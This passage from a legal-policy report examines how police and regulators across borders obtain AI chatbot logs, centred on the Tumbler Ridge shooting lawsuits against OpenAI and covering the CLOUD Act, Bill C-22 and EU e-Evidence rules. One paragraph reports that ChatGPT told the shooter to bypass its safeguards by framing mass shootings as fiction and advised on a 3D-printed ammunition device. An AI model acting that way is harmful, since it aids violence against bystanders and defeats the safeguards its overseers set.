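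Neither news report gives OpenAI's grounds for the challenge, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It may dispute the commissioner's jurisdiction. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, law professor Scassa observes that large US companies such as OpenAI tend to contest Canadian privacy commissioners' authority to investigate them. She was writing about an earlier investigation of ChatGPT by federal and provincial commissioners. B.C. joined that investigation in May 2023, and it ended three years later. OpenAI could also argue that the SCA forbids it from giving chats to a foreign regulator, or that the commissioner's office has demanded more than its investigation needs.

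A foreign company has already lost a similar challenge in the same court. In December 2021 the commissioner ordered Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, to stop offering services in the province that relied on images collected without consent. Clearview applied for judicial review, and the court dismissed the application in 2024, according to Torkin Manes' *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. Clearview then appealed.

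That precedent supports the commissioner's legal position, but if OpenAI's case took as long as Clearview's, the office could be waiting for its documents until 2029. The court may move faster this time because it only has to decide whether OpenAI must answer questions during an investigation, whereas Clearview was contesting the final result of an investigation.

### The lawsuits in California

The B.C. government had also asked OpenAI for the chat history, and the company had refused. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, confirmed this on 21 September when she announced that B.C. had sued in federal court in San Francisco. The province had first announced this step in July. In its reply, as Weichel quotes it, OpenAI promised to work with governments and police but did not mention the logs.

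Victims and their families had already sued there, and the local school district was suing too. The court had 41 cases by November, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. To test that allegation, a court would need OpenAI's internal records as well as the chats.

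OpenAI wanted Canadian courts to hear the cases, arguing that the police officers, mental health workers and school officials who might testify were in British Columbia, outside a California court's subpoena power (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The individual plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. Some of the evidence will be in the other country whichever one hears the cases.

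Meanwhile the parties were arguing over whether the public could read the logs. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents when asked, often on condition that they stay confidential. But once a party files a document with the court, the public generally has a right to see it, and whoever wants it sealed must justify that. The plaintiffs had proposed redactions to the logs, so at least some plaintiffs had evidently read them, probably because OpenAI had to hand them over in the litigation. If B.C. was one of those plaintiffs, it got the logs through the lawsuit after OpenAI had refused to give them to its government.

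On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public interest in access. She considered a blanket request particularly inappropriate because the media had already reported many of the conversations.

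Some of that coverage came from leaks. Mother Jones published accounts of the chats in September and November, the second quoting several unnamed sources. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. It also reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and had later advised her on improving it. These accounts appeared before the police, the commissioner or the court had told the public anything about what was in the logs.

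OpenAI made three arguments that bear on cross-border access, and Corley rejected each.

The first was British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called OpenAI's reference to it "vague". She noted that the motions had been pending for more than a month and that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest. This is a fair answer to OpenAI, but it is less satisfying for other people Van Rootselaar may have mentioned in her chats, such as classmates, who might not know that their names are in the logs or how to object in a California court.

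OpenAI also cited the ongoing RCMP investigation. Corley answered that neither the RCMP nor the B.C. government had asked her to seal anything, and that the province opposed sealing. Police sometimes have good reason to keep evidence secret, for example to avoid alerting a suspect, but they are better placed than OpenAI to say whether secrecy is necessary.

The third argument relied on the SCA. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

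She did allow narrow redactions, including for "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives and other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing those conversations under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT responded to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

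### What the sealing ruling leaves undecided

Corley decided only whether the public could read documents that were already before her, not whether OpenAI must give logs to a foreign investigator. Her ruling gives no new power to a police force or regulator that is not a party to a lawsuit. The B.C. Supreme Court still has to decide whether the commissioner's order is lawful.

Her finding on the SCA is also limited, because OpenAI had the burden of showing that the Act applied and did not meet it. Another company with a fuller argument might persuade another judge, and a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. She also did not hold that B.C.'s privacy law permits companies to publish chats or send them abroad, since OpenAI's reference to that law was too vague to raise the question properly.

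Separately, OpenAI has moved to dismiss all the lawsuits, arguing that the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, the First Amendment, protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn the police. Winning on either point would not make the published logs secret again.

Publication will still help investigators, because the RCMP and the commissioner can read a public court file. But the redactions may remove what the RCMP most wants. Its March application described efforts to trace several firearms, including at least one shotgun, and conversations about weapons are most likely to help with that. The commissioner would still lack OpenAI's answers about its policies and practices. If the police charged somebody with supplying a gun, prosecutors would also want records that OpenAI had certified as complete, rather than extracts the parties chose to file.

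### Bill C-22

On 12 March 2026, six days after the judge signed the RCMP's production order, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act. The bill would let a judge authorise police to ask a foreign company for two kinds of data without going through the treaty process. The summary in the Parliament of Canada's *An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) applies this to foreign entities that provide services to the public "by a means of telecommunication", which seems to include ChatGPT.

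Geist explains that the new tool, which he calls an international production order in his title, is only a request. A judge lets the police ask a company for data, and the company may refuse. The judge's permission still matters because, although US law already lets companies volunteer account data to foreign police, a Canadian court might reject the data as evidence if no judge had approved the request. On Geist's podcast, the Canadian privacy lawyer David Fraser described the provision as a kind of clever legal hack.

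The request covers subscriber information, which identifies an account holder, and transmission data, which concerns how a communication travelled, such as where it came from and when. Van Rootselaar's prompts and ChatGPT's answers would plainly have been excluded, because Canada's Criminal Code excludes from transmission data anything that reveals the substance, meaning or purpose of a communication. To compel OpenAI to produce them, the RCMP would still have needed a US court order, or a Canada-US agreement that let it order OpenAI directly.

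The bill would have added little even on the accounts themselves, since the RCMP knew about both five days after the shooting. Login times and IP addresses might have helped confirm who used the second account. Another part of the bill, more relevant to what went wrong in June 2025, would clarify the power of police to receive and act on certain information given to them voluntarily. That could include a provider's warning, but this part would not require providers to warn police.

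Geist objects that the new request removes safeguards. Under the treaty process, two governments and a foreign court review each request. C-22 replaces that process with review by one Canadian judge, who needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect". This is a lower standard than the reasonable grounds to believe that Canadian police need for a general production order. Rhéal Fortin, a Bloc Québécois MP, complained in the Commons that the lower standard was hardly a threshold at all.

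The objection is strongest when the name on an account is itself sensitive, such as when police want to identify an anonymous critic or someone who asked a chatbot about an illegal drug. It is weaker as a defence of the existing US review, because American police can already get basic subscriber details with a subpoena that no judge has approved. Geist's concern also does not apply to the chats, because C-22 keeps the foreign court's review for those.

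The government's general case for the bill is that police need it and Canada has fallen behind its allies. Kevin Lamoureux, a parliamentary secretary, told the Commons in April that Winnipeg's police chief and police association supported the bill as a way to deal with extortion. He also said Canada was the only member of the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, without a lawful access regime. He was defending the whole bill, not the foreign requests in particular.

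Geist himself supplies a more specific argument for those requests. He acknowledges that the treaty process takes months, while investigations of child exploitation, terrorism and organised crime routinely depend on data that foreign platforms hold. Justice Canada officials said at a briefing on Bill C-2, an earlier version of the legislation, that they intended the international provisions to let Canada ratify a new protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. One article of the protocol lets police order subscriber information directly from companies in other member countries. Canada could join the protocol without accepting that article, as its federal privacy commissioner recommended.

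The House of Commons has passed C-22. As of 18 June 2026, the Senate had not yet considered the bill, according to openparliament.ca's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026).

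## The US CLOUD Act and its agreements with other countries

If Canada had an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act, the RCMP could have sent an order for Van Rootselaar's chats directly to OpenAI, and US law would have allowed the company to comply. Congress passed the Act in 2018, partly to settle a dispute over emails stored in Dublin.

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Ireland. It argued that a US warrant has no force abroad and that prosecutors should ask Ireland for the emails through the treaty between the two countries. Prosecutors replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so no search would take place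 in Ireland.

Two judges ruled for the government, and Microsoft accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal. In 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft because it found nothing in the SCA, which dates from 1986, to suggest that Congress meant the act's warrants to reach data abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, and Congress passed the CLOUD Act a month later. Prosecutors then obtained a new warrant under the CLOUD Act, and the Court ended the case without deciding who was right.

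Microsoft's position was awkward because a company's choice of data centre would have determined what the police could read. Some providers moved data between countries automatically, so investigators might not have known which government to ask. But the government's position invited other countries to claim the same power over data in the United States.

### What the Act changed

One half of the Act settles the Microsoft question in the government's favour by requiring providers covered by the SCA to preserve and disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is in the United States or abroad. Storing ChatGPT data in Europe therefore does not protect a European business from a US warrant if OpenAI can retrieve the data. The business may have some protection if it alone holds the encryption keys, because the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt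 what they store.

The other half of the Act concerns foreign governments. Richard Salgado, a former federal prosecutor, ran Google's work on law enforcement requests for 13 years. In *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, Salgado (2025) told a House subcommittee that before the Act, US providers were presumptively forbidden to disclose content to foreign governments, and that a violation can be a felony. No exception covered foreign court orders, however legitimate the case. British detectives investigating a murder in Britain by a British suspect still had to go through the US government to read his emails.

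The Act lifts that ban for countries that sign an executive agreement with the United States. The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, must certify that the country's laws robustly protect privacy and civil liberties. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement, but *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* notes that blocking it would take a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

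An agreement only permits a US provider to answer a foreign order. Any compulsion comes from the foreign country's own law.

### How a British order reaches a US provider

Suppose detectives in Leeds want the ChatGPT conversations of a local man suspected of planning a poisoning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019) sets out the following procedure.

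1. The detectives obtain an order under British law, such as an overseas production order from a judge. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the order must rest on specific, credible facts.
2. The order names a particular person, account, device or other identifier. British authorities must make reasonable efforts to establish that the user is not in the United States and is not a US citizen or permanent resident.
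3. Britain's designated authority, the Investigatory Powers Unit of the Home Office, reviews the order and certifies in writing that it is lawful and complies with the agreement.
4. The unit sends the order directly to OpenAI, states that it is invoking the agreement, and gives the company someone to contact with questions.
5. OpenAI sends the conversations to the unit or objects. It should normally take an objection to the Home Office first, and may go to the US Justice Department if that fails. If the department concludes that Britain cannot properly invoke the agreement, the agreement does not apply to that order.

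No US judge has to approve the order, and US officials don't have to see it unless OpenAI objects. The agreement requires oversight by a court or other independent authority, but this can wait until proceedings to enforce the order. For American orders to British companies, a team in the U.S. Department of Justice's Office of International Affairs does the Home Office's job.

Preservation requests have a lower threshold. British authorities can ask a provider to preserve data in connection with any crime, for 90 days and then for up to 90 more. They can also request an account holder's details for any crime.

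Some limits could matter a great deal for AI cases. British police may not target a company incorporated in the United States, so if a Delaware start-up's AI agent defrauded pensioners in Leeds, the police would need the treaty to get the start-up's logs. They also cannot request data on everyone who asked ChatGPT about a certain poison. An investigator who had the text of a prompt but no name or account would have to argue that the text was a "specific identifier".

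Britain also may not issue an order on another government's behalf, so Canada could not have obtained the Tumbler Ridge logs by asking Britain to order them. Britain needs US consent to pass data it receives to a third country, unless the data is already public.

### How the agreements are being used

*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) analysed the Justice Department's first report to Congress on the agreement. From October 2022 to October 2024, Britain sent US providers 20,142 orders and the United States sent British providers 63. Britain credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024 and to identifying 41 threats to life.

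Of the British orders, 20,105 relied on the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance law, and most of these were for wiretaps. Only 37 were overseas production orders for stored data, the kind best suited to obtaining past chatbot conversations. Britain also kept sending treaty requests at the same rate as before. The agreement has therefore given Britain a new power to intercept messages as they are sent, but there is much less evidence that it has replaced the slow treaty process for getting stored records. The published figures do not show whether any order went to an AI company.

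Some British providers hesitated to comply with the American orders because they feared liability under British data protection law, and this uncertainty slowed investigators down. The agreement declares such disclosures compatible with both countries' privacy laws, but the Justice Department complained that the British government had done little to tell companies so. Britain was considering an amendment to remove the doubt.

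| Partner | Status |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Signed October 2019; in force since October 2022, for five years unless extended |
| Australia | Signed December 2021; in force since January 2024; apparently not fully operational in June 2025 |
| Canada | Formal talks since 2022; no agreement by August 2026 |
| European Union | Talks opened in 2019 and resumed in 2023; still under way in June 2025 |

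Canadian requests under the treaty take roughly three to six months, according to *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (Salgado, 2026). Canada's intelligence service, unlike the police, cannot use the treaty. A committee of Canadian parliamentarians that oversees intelligence has urged the government to prioritize a CLOUD Act agreement.

### Britain's order to Apple

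In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it a way to read iCloud backups protected by end-to-end encryption, which even Apple cannot read. The reported order covered users worldwide and relied on the Investigatory Powers Act, not Britain's agreement with the United States. The agreement cannot be used to make a provider decrypt data, but once Apple could read the backups, it would have let Apple give many of them to Britain.

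Members of Congress from both parties objected, and some asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Britain had breached the agreement. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote that such a demand, if the reports were accurate, would clearly violate Americans' privacy. President Trump raised the matter with Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but that October the press reported a new order limited to British users. A year later, the issue still seemed unresolved to Salgado.

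The secrecy of the order damaged trust as much as the demand itself. The Justice Department's report to Congress, written a few months before news of the order came out, does not mention it, and Salgado suggests that the department may not have known about it. He also describes a newer British power to make companies give advance notice of changes that could affect surveillance, including changes to how long they keep users' data. If Britain used this power on an AI company, the company might have to tell the Home Office before it started deleting chat logs sooner, and could be forbidden to tell anyone else. There is no public evidence that Britain has used the power on an AI company.

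Salgado's remedies, which he set out in his Lawfare articles and his testimony, would make agreements harder to qualify for and easier to monitor:

- The Act would count it against a country if it made providers weaken security, keep a minimum amount of data or store data locally.
- The Act would recognise cybersecurity as a US national interest, and providers would be free to tell the Justice Department about foreign demands.
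- The US government would receive notice of each foreign order and, in defined cases, have a short time to object.
- Britain and other partners would have to try the agreement before sending a treaty request.

In CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, he and Matt Perault also urged the United States to sign agreements with more countries and to get better at detecting misuse.

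In 2024, providers warned the Justice Department that British law could be used to block security improvements. The department treated their concerns as irrelevant to the CLOUD Act's criteria for renewing an agreement. That reading of the Act is defensible, which is why Salgado wants Congress to change the wording. The Home Office values the agreement for giving it "more data, more quickly than ever before", so it would probably not welcome a waiting period for American review.

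After members of Congress warned that Bill C-22 could keep Canada from getting a CLOUD Act agreement, Canada's House of Commons partly conceded by adding language against orders that require decryption or create a "systemic vulnerability". Salgado replied that the bill defines that term too narrowly because it excludes risks confined to one target's information, even though a tool built to access one user's data can be reused against others.

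His case on encryption is strong, although he consults for communications providers and his proposals would suit them. His objection to retention rules is less convincing when applied to AI agents. It is aimed at governments that make companies stockpile data about people who are not under suspicion, but a broadly worded ban could also penalise a country for requiring companies to keep agents' activity logs long enough to investigate an accident.

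### Whether the SCA covers AI chats

The Act's duty to produce data held abroad applies only to the two kinds of service the SCA covers. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive communications, as email does. A remote computing service provides computer storage or processing to the public. Congress wrote these definitions in 1986, long before anyone could converse with a computer program run by a company. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) shows that they still shape the CLOUD Act and international instruments on access to data.

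Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chatbots are covered. For more than 20 years, she writes, US courts have readily treated exchanges between a user's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries and information typed into online forms as "contents". A prompt is much like a query, and the chatbot's answer also conveys the substance of the exchange. She concludes that AI companies provide at least one of the two kinds of service.

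Other lawyers mostly agree, but with less confidence. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) reports that a panel of privacy lawyers thought many chatbots probably fit both definitions, but accepted that a court could decide otherwise because of the Act's outdated wording. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly on the point by mid-2026. In December Judge Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the SCA applies to ChatGPT.

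One of the two main arguments against coverage is that OpenAI is a party to the conversation, not a carrier of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the Act does not apply to government access to records held by a party to the communication. Pfefferkorn's website cases do not fully answer this argument, because a message can be an electronic communication without its recipient being a communication service. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was not such a service merely because passengers sent it their details through its website. But ChatGPT looks much more like a remote computing service than JetBlue did, because OpenAI sells the processing of what users type, while JetBlue sold flights.

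The other argument concerns what the company does with the data. The Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the service holds it "solely" to provide storage or processing, and only if it meets a further condition on what else the provider may use the content for. A man accused of murdering his brother sought the brother's messages from Snap and Meta. In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that both companies fell outside the Act because they could use their customers' content for their own business purposes. On this reasoning, an AI company that trains its models on users' chats would struggle to claim the Act's protection for those chats. It would have a better claim for business data that it does not train on.

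Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, called the ruling unprecedented. They argued that almost any commercial provider scans content for malware or uses it to improve its service, and that Congress knew in 1986 that businesses would run these services. Salgado has consulted for Meta, but their objection is serious because the court's theory would leave little of the ban on disclosure. The companies took the case to the California Supreme Court. Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications* describes how the Wikimedia Foundation and groups from Pakistan, India and Canada asked that court to reject the ruling.

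Congress could settle the matter. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a new definition of "processing services" to fit modern systems, and a single rule requiring US authorities to get a warrant for content.

### What follows in each case

If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, police in a country without a CLOUD Act agreement generally need mutual legal assistance to get the content of chats. British and Australian police can instead use their countries' agreements with the United States.

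If the SCA does not cover ChatGPT, its ban on disclosing content does not apply there. That would help the RCMP, but OpenAI would also lose a legal reason to refuse worse requests. Salgado and Perault give a hypothetical example in the 2024 paper attached to Salgado's testimony, in which Iran orders Microsoft to tap the email of a dissident who is organising a protest. Microsoft can reply that US law forbids it. An AI company outside the SCA would have to rely on its own policy, and policies differ between companies. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, while xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lists a subpoena among the kinds of legal process it accepts.

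US investigators could also lose access to data abroad, because the duty to produce data "within or outside of the United States" binds only providers that the SCA covers. A US prosecutor who wanted chats from another provider's Dublin server could face the argument Microsoft made in 2013. A subpoena can reach documents that a company controls abroad, but the US Constitution probably requires a warrant for the content of chats. Best Lawyers draws that conclusion from *Chatrie*, a recent Supreme Court decision about location data held by Google. It is doubtful that an ordinary search warrant, issued outside the SCA, reaches a foreign server.

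The US-UK agreement uses broader language than the SCA. It applies to any private company that gives the public the ability "to process or store computer data", which describes ChatGPT well, and to firms that store such data for that company. A British order could therefore go to OpenAI or to a cloud company that holds its logs. If the SCA did not apply, the agreement would have no SCA ban to lift.

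### A US warrant for data in the EU

Suppose a US court issues a warrant ordering OpenAI to produce a French user's chats, which its Irish subsidiary holds. If the US parent controls the data and the Stored Communications Act applies, the CLOUD Act requires OpenAI to produce the chats. Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise the warrant by itself, and in 2019 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that providers would rarely have other lawful grounds to comply without an international agreement. OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it refused, but regulators could fine the Irish subsidiary up to 4% of the group's worldwide annual turnover if it complied.

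The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel or change an order because of such a conflict, but not when the conflict is with the GDPR. The provider has 14 days to ask, and must reasonably believe that the user is not a US citizen or resident and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government must have a CLOUD Act agreement in force and give providers similar rights to object. No EU country has an agreement.

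OpenAI could still rely on comity, an older doctrine under which US judges weigh a foreign state's interests against those of the US. The Act preserves comity, but the outcome is hard to predict. US courts have long held that a foreign ban on disclosure does not automatically excuse a company from producing evidence. OpenAI's lawyers would probably ask prosecutors to narrow the order or to use the treaty with Ireland. An EU-US agreement could provide the international basis that Article 48 requires and, depending on its terms, let OpenAI use the Act's own procedure when an order conflicts with European law.

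### No route for AI regulators or safety institutes

The US-UK agreement gives the UK direct access to American providers, but every order must be for preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting a serious crime. The UK AI Security Institute therefore cannot use the agreement to find out why a model malfunctioned. A regulator checking whether a chatbot is safe for children cannot use it either, unless the regulator is also investigating a serious crime and has the power under British law to seek an order.

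Treating an AI incident as a crime would not always let police obtain the logs under the agreement. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, basic unauthorised access to a computer carries at most two years in prison, which is below the agreement's three-year threshold. Deliberately or recklessly impairing a computer carries up to ten years. Police may therefore be unable to order an agent's logs if it breaks into a system without impairing it. If nobody intended the break-in, there may be no offence at all.

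Even a valid order would not give safety investigators every record they might need. The agreement covers communications, data stored or processed for a user, related metadata and account details. That would include prompts and answers, and probably records of an agent's tool calls. It may not include notes by the provider's safety reviewers, and it does not cover the change log or training records that could explain the model's behaviour.

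## Cybercrime treaties and the EU e-Evidence Regulation

Only Britain and Australia have CLOUD Act agreements in force. Prosecutors elsewhere who want the content of chats from a US provider normally depend on mutual legal assistance, which is usually too slow for a log that the provider will delete in 30 days. The 2001 Budapest Convention lets police have the log preserved while they wait, and a newer UN treaty gives a different group of countries much the same power. The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, courts in one member state can send binding orders directly to a provider in another.

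All three instruments sort data into the same categories. Subscriber data identifies the account holder. Traffic data shows when and from where somebody used the service. Content data includes the prompts and answers.

### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the Convention on Cybercrime and opened it for signature in Budapest in November 2001. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain, but not China or Russia. The Convention's powers to collect evidence apply to any crime that has left electronic evidence, not just hacking, so they cover a murder planned with a chatbot.

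Article 29 of the Budapest Convention matters most for chat logs. It lets one country ask another to preserve particular stored data before sending a full request for it. The police must describe the offence, identify the data and explain why they need it, but they do not yet have to meet the other country's standard for a search warrant. The other country must then preserve the data for at least 60 days. If the full request arrives in that time, it must keep preserving the data until it decides on the request.

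Article 35 of the Budapest Convention requires every member to staff a contact point around the clock so that preservation requests can be handled quickly. A detective in Tokyo can therefore get a request to an American official on a Sunday night.

Getting the preserved content still requires ordinary mutual legal assistance. Members must respond faster when data is likely to disappear, but the Convention sets no deadline.

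The Convention's definition of a service provider does not clearly cover chatbot providers. It covers companies that give users "the ability to communicate by means of a computer system", and companies that process or store data for such a service or its users. A person typing to ChatGPT is communicating by computer, but perhaps only with OpenAI's machine and not with other people. The definition matters little for preservation, because Article 29 applies to stored data regardless of who holds it. A member can also order any person in its territory to produce data they control. The definition matters more under the Convention's Second Additional Protocol, which creates powers specifically over service providers.

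### The Second Additional Protocol

The Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, offers three faster routes:

- **Direct orders** (Article 7). Police can order a provider in another member country to disclose subscriber data. If it has not answered after 30 days, they can ask its government to enforce the order.
- **Orders through the other government** (Article 8). These cover subscriber and traffic data. The government should try to serve the provider within 45 days, and must give it no more than 20 days to produce subscriber data or 45 days to produce traffic data.
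- **Emergencies** (Article 9). If there is a significant and imminent risk to somebody's life or safety, police can ask through the round-the-clock contact points for any stored data, including content, without a mutual assistance request.

None of these routes lets police obtain the content of a chat outside an emergency. In an emergency, the Protocol would give foreign police a formal way to request information that the FBI already seems to share informally.

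The Protocol takes effect only after five countries have ratified it. Serbia and Japan did so in 2023. Canada has signed it, and part of its Bill C-22 would help it ratify. *(Un)forced Errors* (Khoo, Israel and Robertson, 2026) asked MPs to suspend work on that part until the government was open about its plans for the Protocol and for a CLOUD Act agreement. Khoo and her colleagues worried that MPs were laying the groundwork for foreign access to Canadians' data without having seen the treaties. Their objection is partly about timing, which matters because a legislature that changes domestic law first has less room to argue about the treaty afterwards.

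### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia, which never joined the Budapest Convention, pushed for a UN alternative. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and it drew around 70 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia, Britain and the EU but not the United States. It remains open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Signing alone does not oblige a country to use the treaty's procedures.

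Those procedures closely resemble the Budapest Convention's. They include expedited preservation, a round-the-clock contact network, and mutual assistance for all three kinds of stored data. The definition of a service provider is almost the same, so it is similarly unclear whether chatbot providers are covered. The UN treaty has no equivalent of the Protocol's direct orders to companies.

The main difference is which crimes countries must help each other with. Cooperation covers the offences the treaty defines, such as hacking and online child abuse, and extends to electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country's own law determines which crimes carry such a sentence.

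Human Rights Watch, the EFF and other critics object that some governments punish criticism of the ruler or same-sex relationships that severely. Chatbot logs would be useful evidence in such cases, since people use chatbots to draft political articles and ask about their own sexuality. Critics add that the treaty leaves most safeguards, such as approval by a judge, to national law. They also worry that prosecutors could mistake security research for hacking.

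The treaty's supporters reply that it contains more human rights protection than earlier UN crime treaties. One paragraph rules out interpreting the treaty as permission to suppress human rights. Iran forced a vote to delete that paragraph and lost. A country may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

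These replies are fairly convincing where the log is in a country with independent courts and officials who examine requests. They are weak where both governments want to punish the user, because the right to refuse a request protects the user only if a government uses it. Two such governments could cooperate without a treaty, but a treaty gives them a ready procedure and some legitimacy.

The UN treaty will change little for chats held by US companies unless the United States joins. It could matter more for Chinese AI companies, since China is outside the Budapest Convention. If China and Brazil both ratified the treaty, for example, Brazilian police could ask China to preserve a chat log and then hand it over.

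### Orders under the e-Evidence Regulation

The e-Evidence Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), has applied since 18 August 2026. It creates the European Production Order, which requires a provider to hand over data, and the European Preservation Order, which requires a provider to keep data that an authority intends to request later. Denmark does not take part.

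Every provider that offers covered services in the EU must have an office or a legal representative there to receive orders, regardless of where it stores the data.

1. A judge issues or approves the order if it is for content or most traffic data. A public prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber data, or a preservation order of any kind.
2. The authority sends a certificate summarising the order to the provider's office or representative, which must start preserving the data at once.
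3. If the order is for content or most traffic data, the authority also notifies its counterpart in the country where the office or representative is. It can skip this step if it reasonably believes that the crime took place in its own country and that the person whose data it wants lives there.
4. The notified country has ten days to refuse.
5. The provider hands over the data within ten days of receiving the certificate, or within eight hours in an emergency.

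The notified country can refuse an order if legal privilege or press protection in that country covers the data, if disclosure would, in exceptional circumstances, manifestly breach a fundamental right, if the order would amount to trying someone twice for the same crime, or if the conduct is not a crime there. The last ground is unavailable for listed categories of offence that carry at least three years in prison in the issuing country. In an emergency, the notified country has 96 hours to object, and the data may already have been handed over by then. If it objects, the authority that has the data must delete it or restrict its use.

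Under the e-Evidence Regulation, subscriber data is available for any crime. Content and most traffic data require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or one of several listed offences regardless of sentence. The list includes terrorism, as well as child sexual abuse, payment fraud and attacks on computer systems if they are committed by computer. An EU court could therefore order disclosure of the logs of an AI agent used to break into a computer, even if the maximum sentence for the offence was two years. The US-UK agreement's three-year threshold, by contrast, excludes basic unauthorised access under British law.

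The Regulation defines content as any digital data other than subscriber or traffic data. This probably covers an agent's tool calls and written reasoning if the provider stores them, and perhaps the flags that abuse detectors attach to a conversation. But an order for content must name a user or another unique identifier, such as an account name, so it would be a poor tool for getting the change log of a model that millions of people use. An order also covers only the data the provider has when it receives the order, so the provider cannot produce a chat it has already lawfully deleted.

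Suspects and their lawyers can also request an order where national law allows it. That might help someone like the Brazilian farmer, whose lawyer complained that investigators had seen only his side of the conversation.

### Whether the Regulation covers chatbots

An online service that is not an ordinary communications service like email falls under the Regulation if its users can communicate with each other, or if it stores or processes data for them and storage is "a defining component" of the service. The recitals, which explain the articles, exclude a service whose users can communicate only with the provider, unless it meets the storage condition.

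ChatGPT lets several people join a group chat, so that feature probably passes the first test. Whether an ordinary conversation between one user and ChatGPT is covered depends on the storage test. A prosecutor has the better case that consumer accounts pass it, because a saved history is much of what an account adds to the bare model. ChatGPT keeps that history searchable, stores uploaded files and saves facts about the user. OpenAI could answer that people use ChatGPT for its answers, and that temporary chats work well without a lasting history.

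The prosecutor's argument that the Regulation applies is weak for business connections with zero data retention, which are marketed on the promise that nothing is stored. A provider can resist enforcement by arguing that its service is outside the Regulation, so a court will probably have to decide whether such services are covered.

When an AI company's customer is a business, the order must normally go to whoever decides how and why to process the data. For a bank's internal assistant, that is usually the bank. The authority can order the AI company directly only if it cannot identify the customer despite reasonable efforts, or if approaching the customer might harm the investigation, for example because the customer is a suspect.

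### Conflicts with US law

Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, warns American providers that a valid EU order does not make disclosure lawful in the United States, because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may forbid them to hand over content. Under the Regulation's procedure for this conflict, the provider must object within ten days, and it cannot object solely because the data is stored abroad. If the authority that issued the order wants to maintain it, a court in that authority's country decides whether the foreign law applies and forbids disclosure. If so, the court weighs the interests protected by that law against factors such as where the suspect and victims live and how serious the crime is. The order is suspended during this process, but the provider must keep the data.

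A German court might well uphold an order involving a German suspect and victim, since the American interest in those chats is small. The provider would then have to choose between breaking US law and risking a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. Judge Corley's finding that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA covers ChatGPT would help the prosecutor, though it does not bind a European court.

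The conflict may be milder for OpenAI's European users, because its Irish company serves them under Irish law, according to its law enforcement policy (OpenAI, 2025). Whether the SCA still restricts disclosure probably depends on how much control the American parent has over the data.

### The first months

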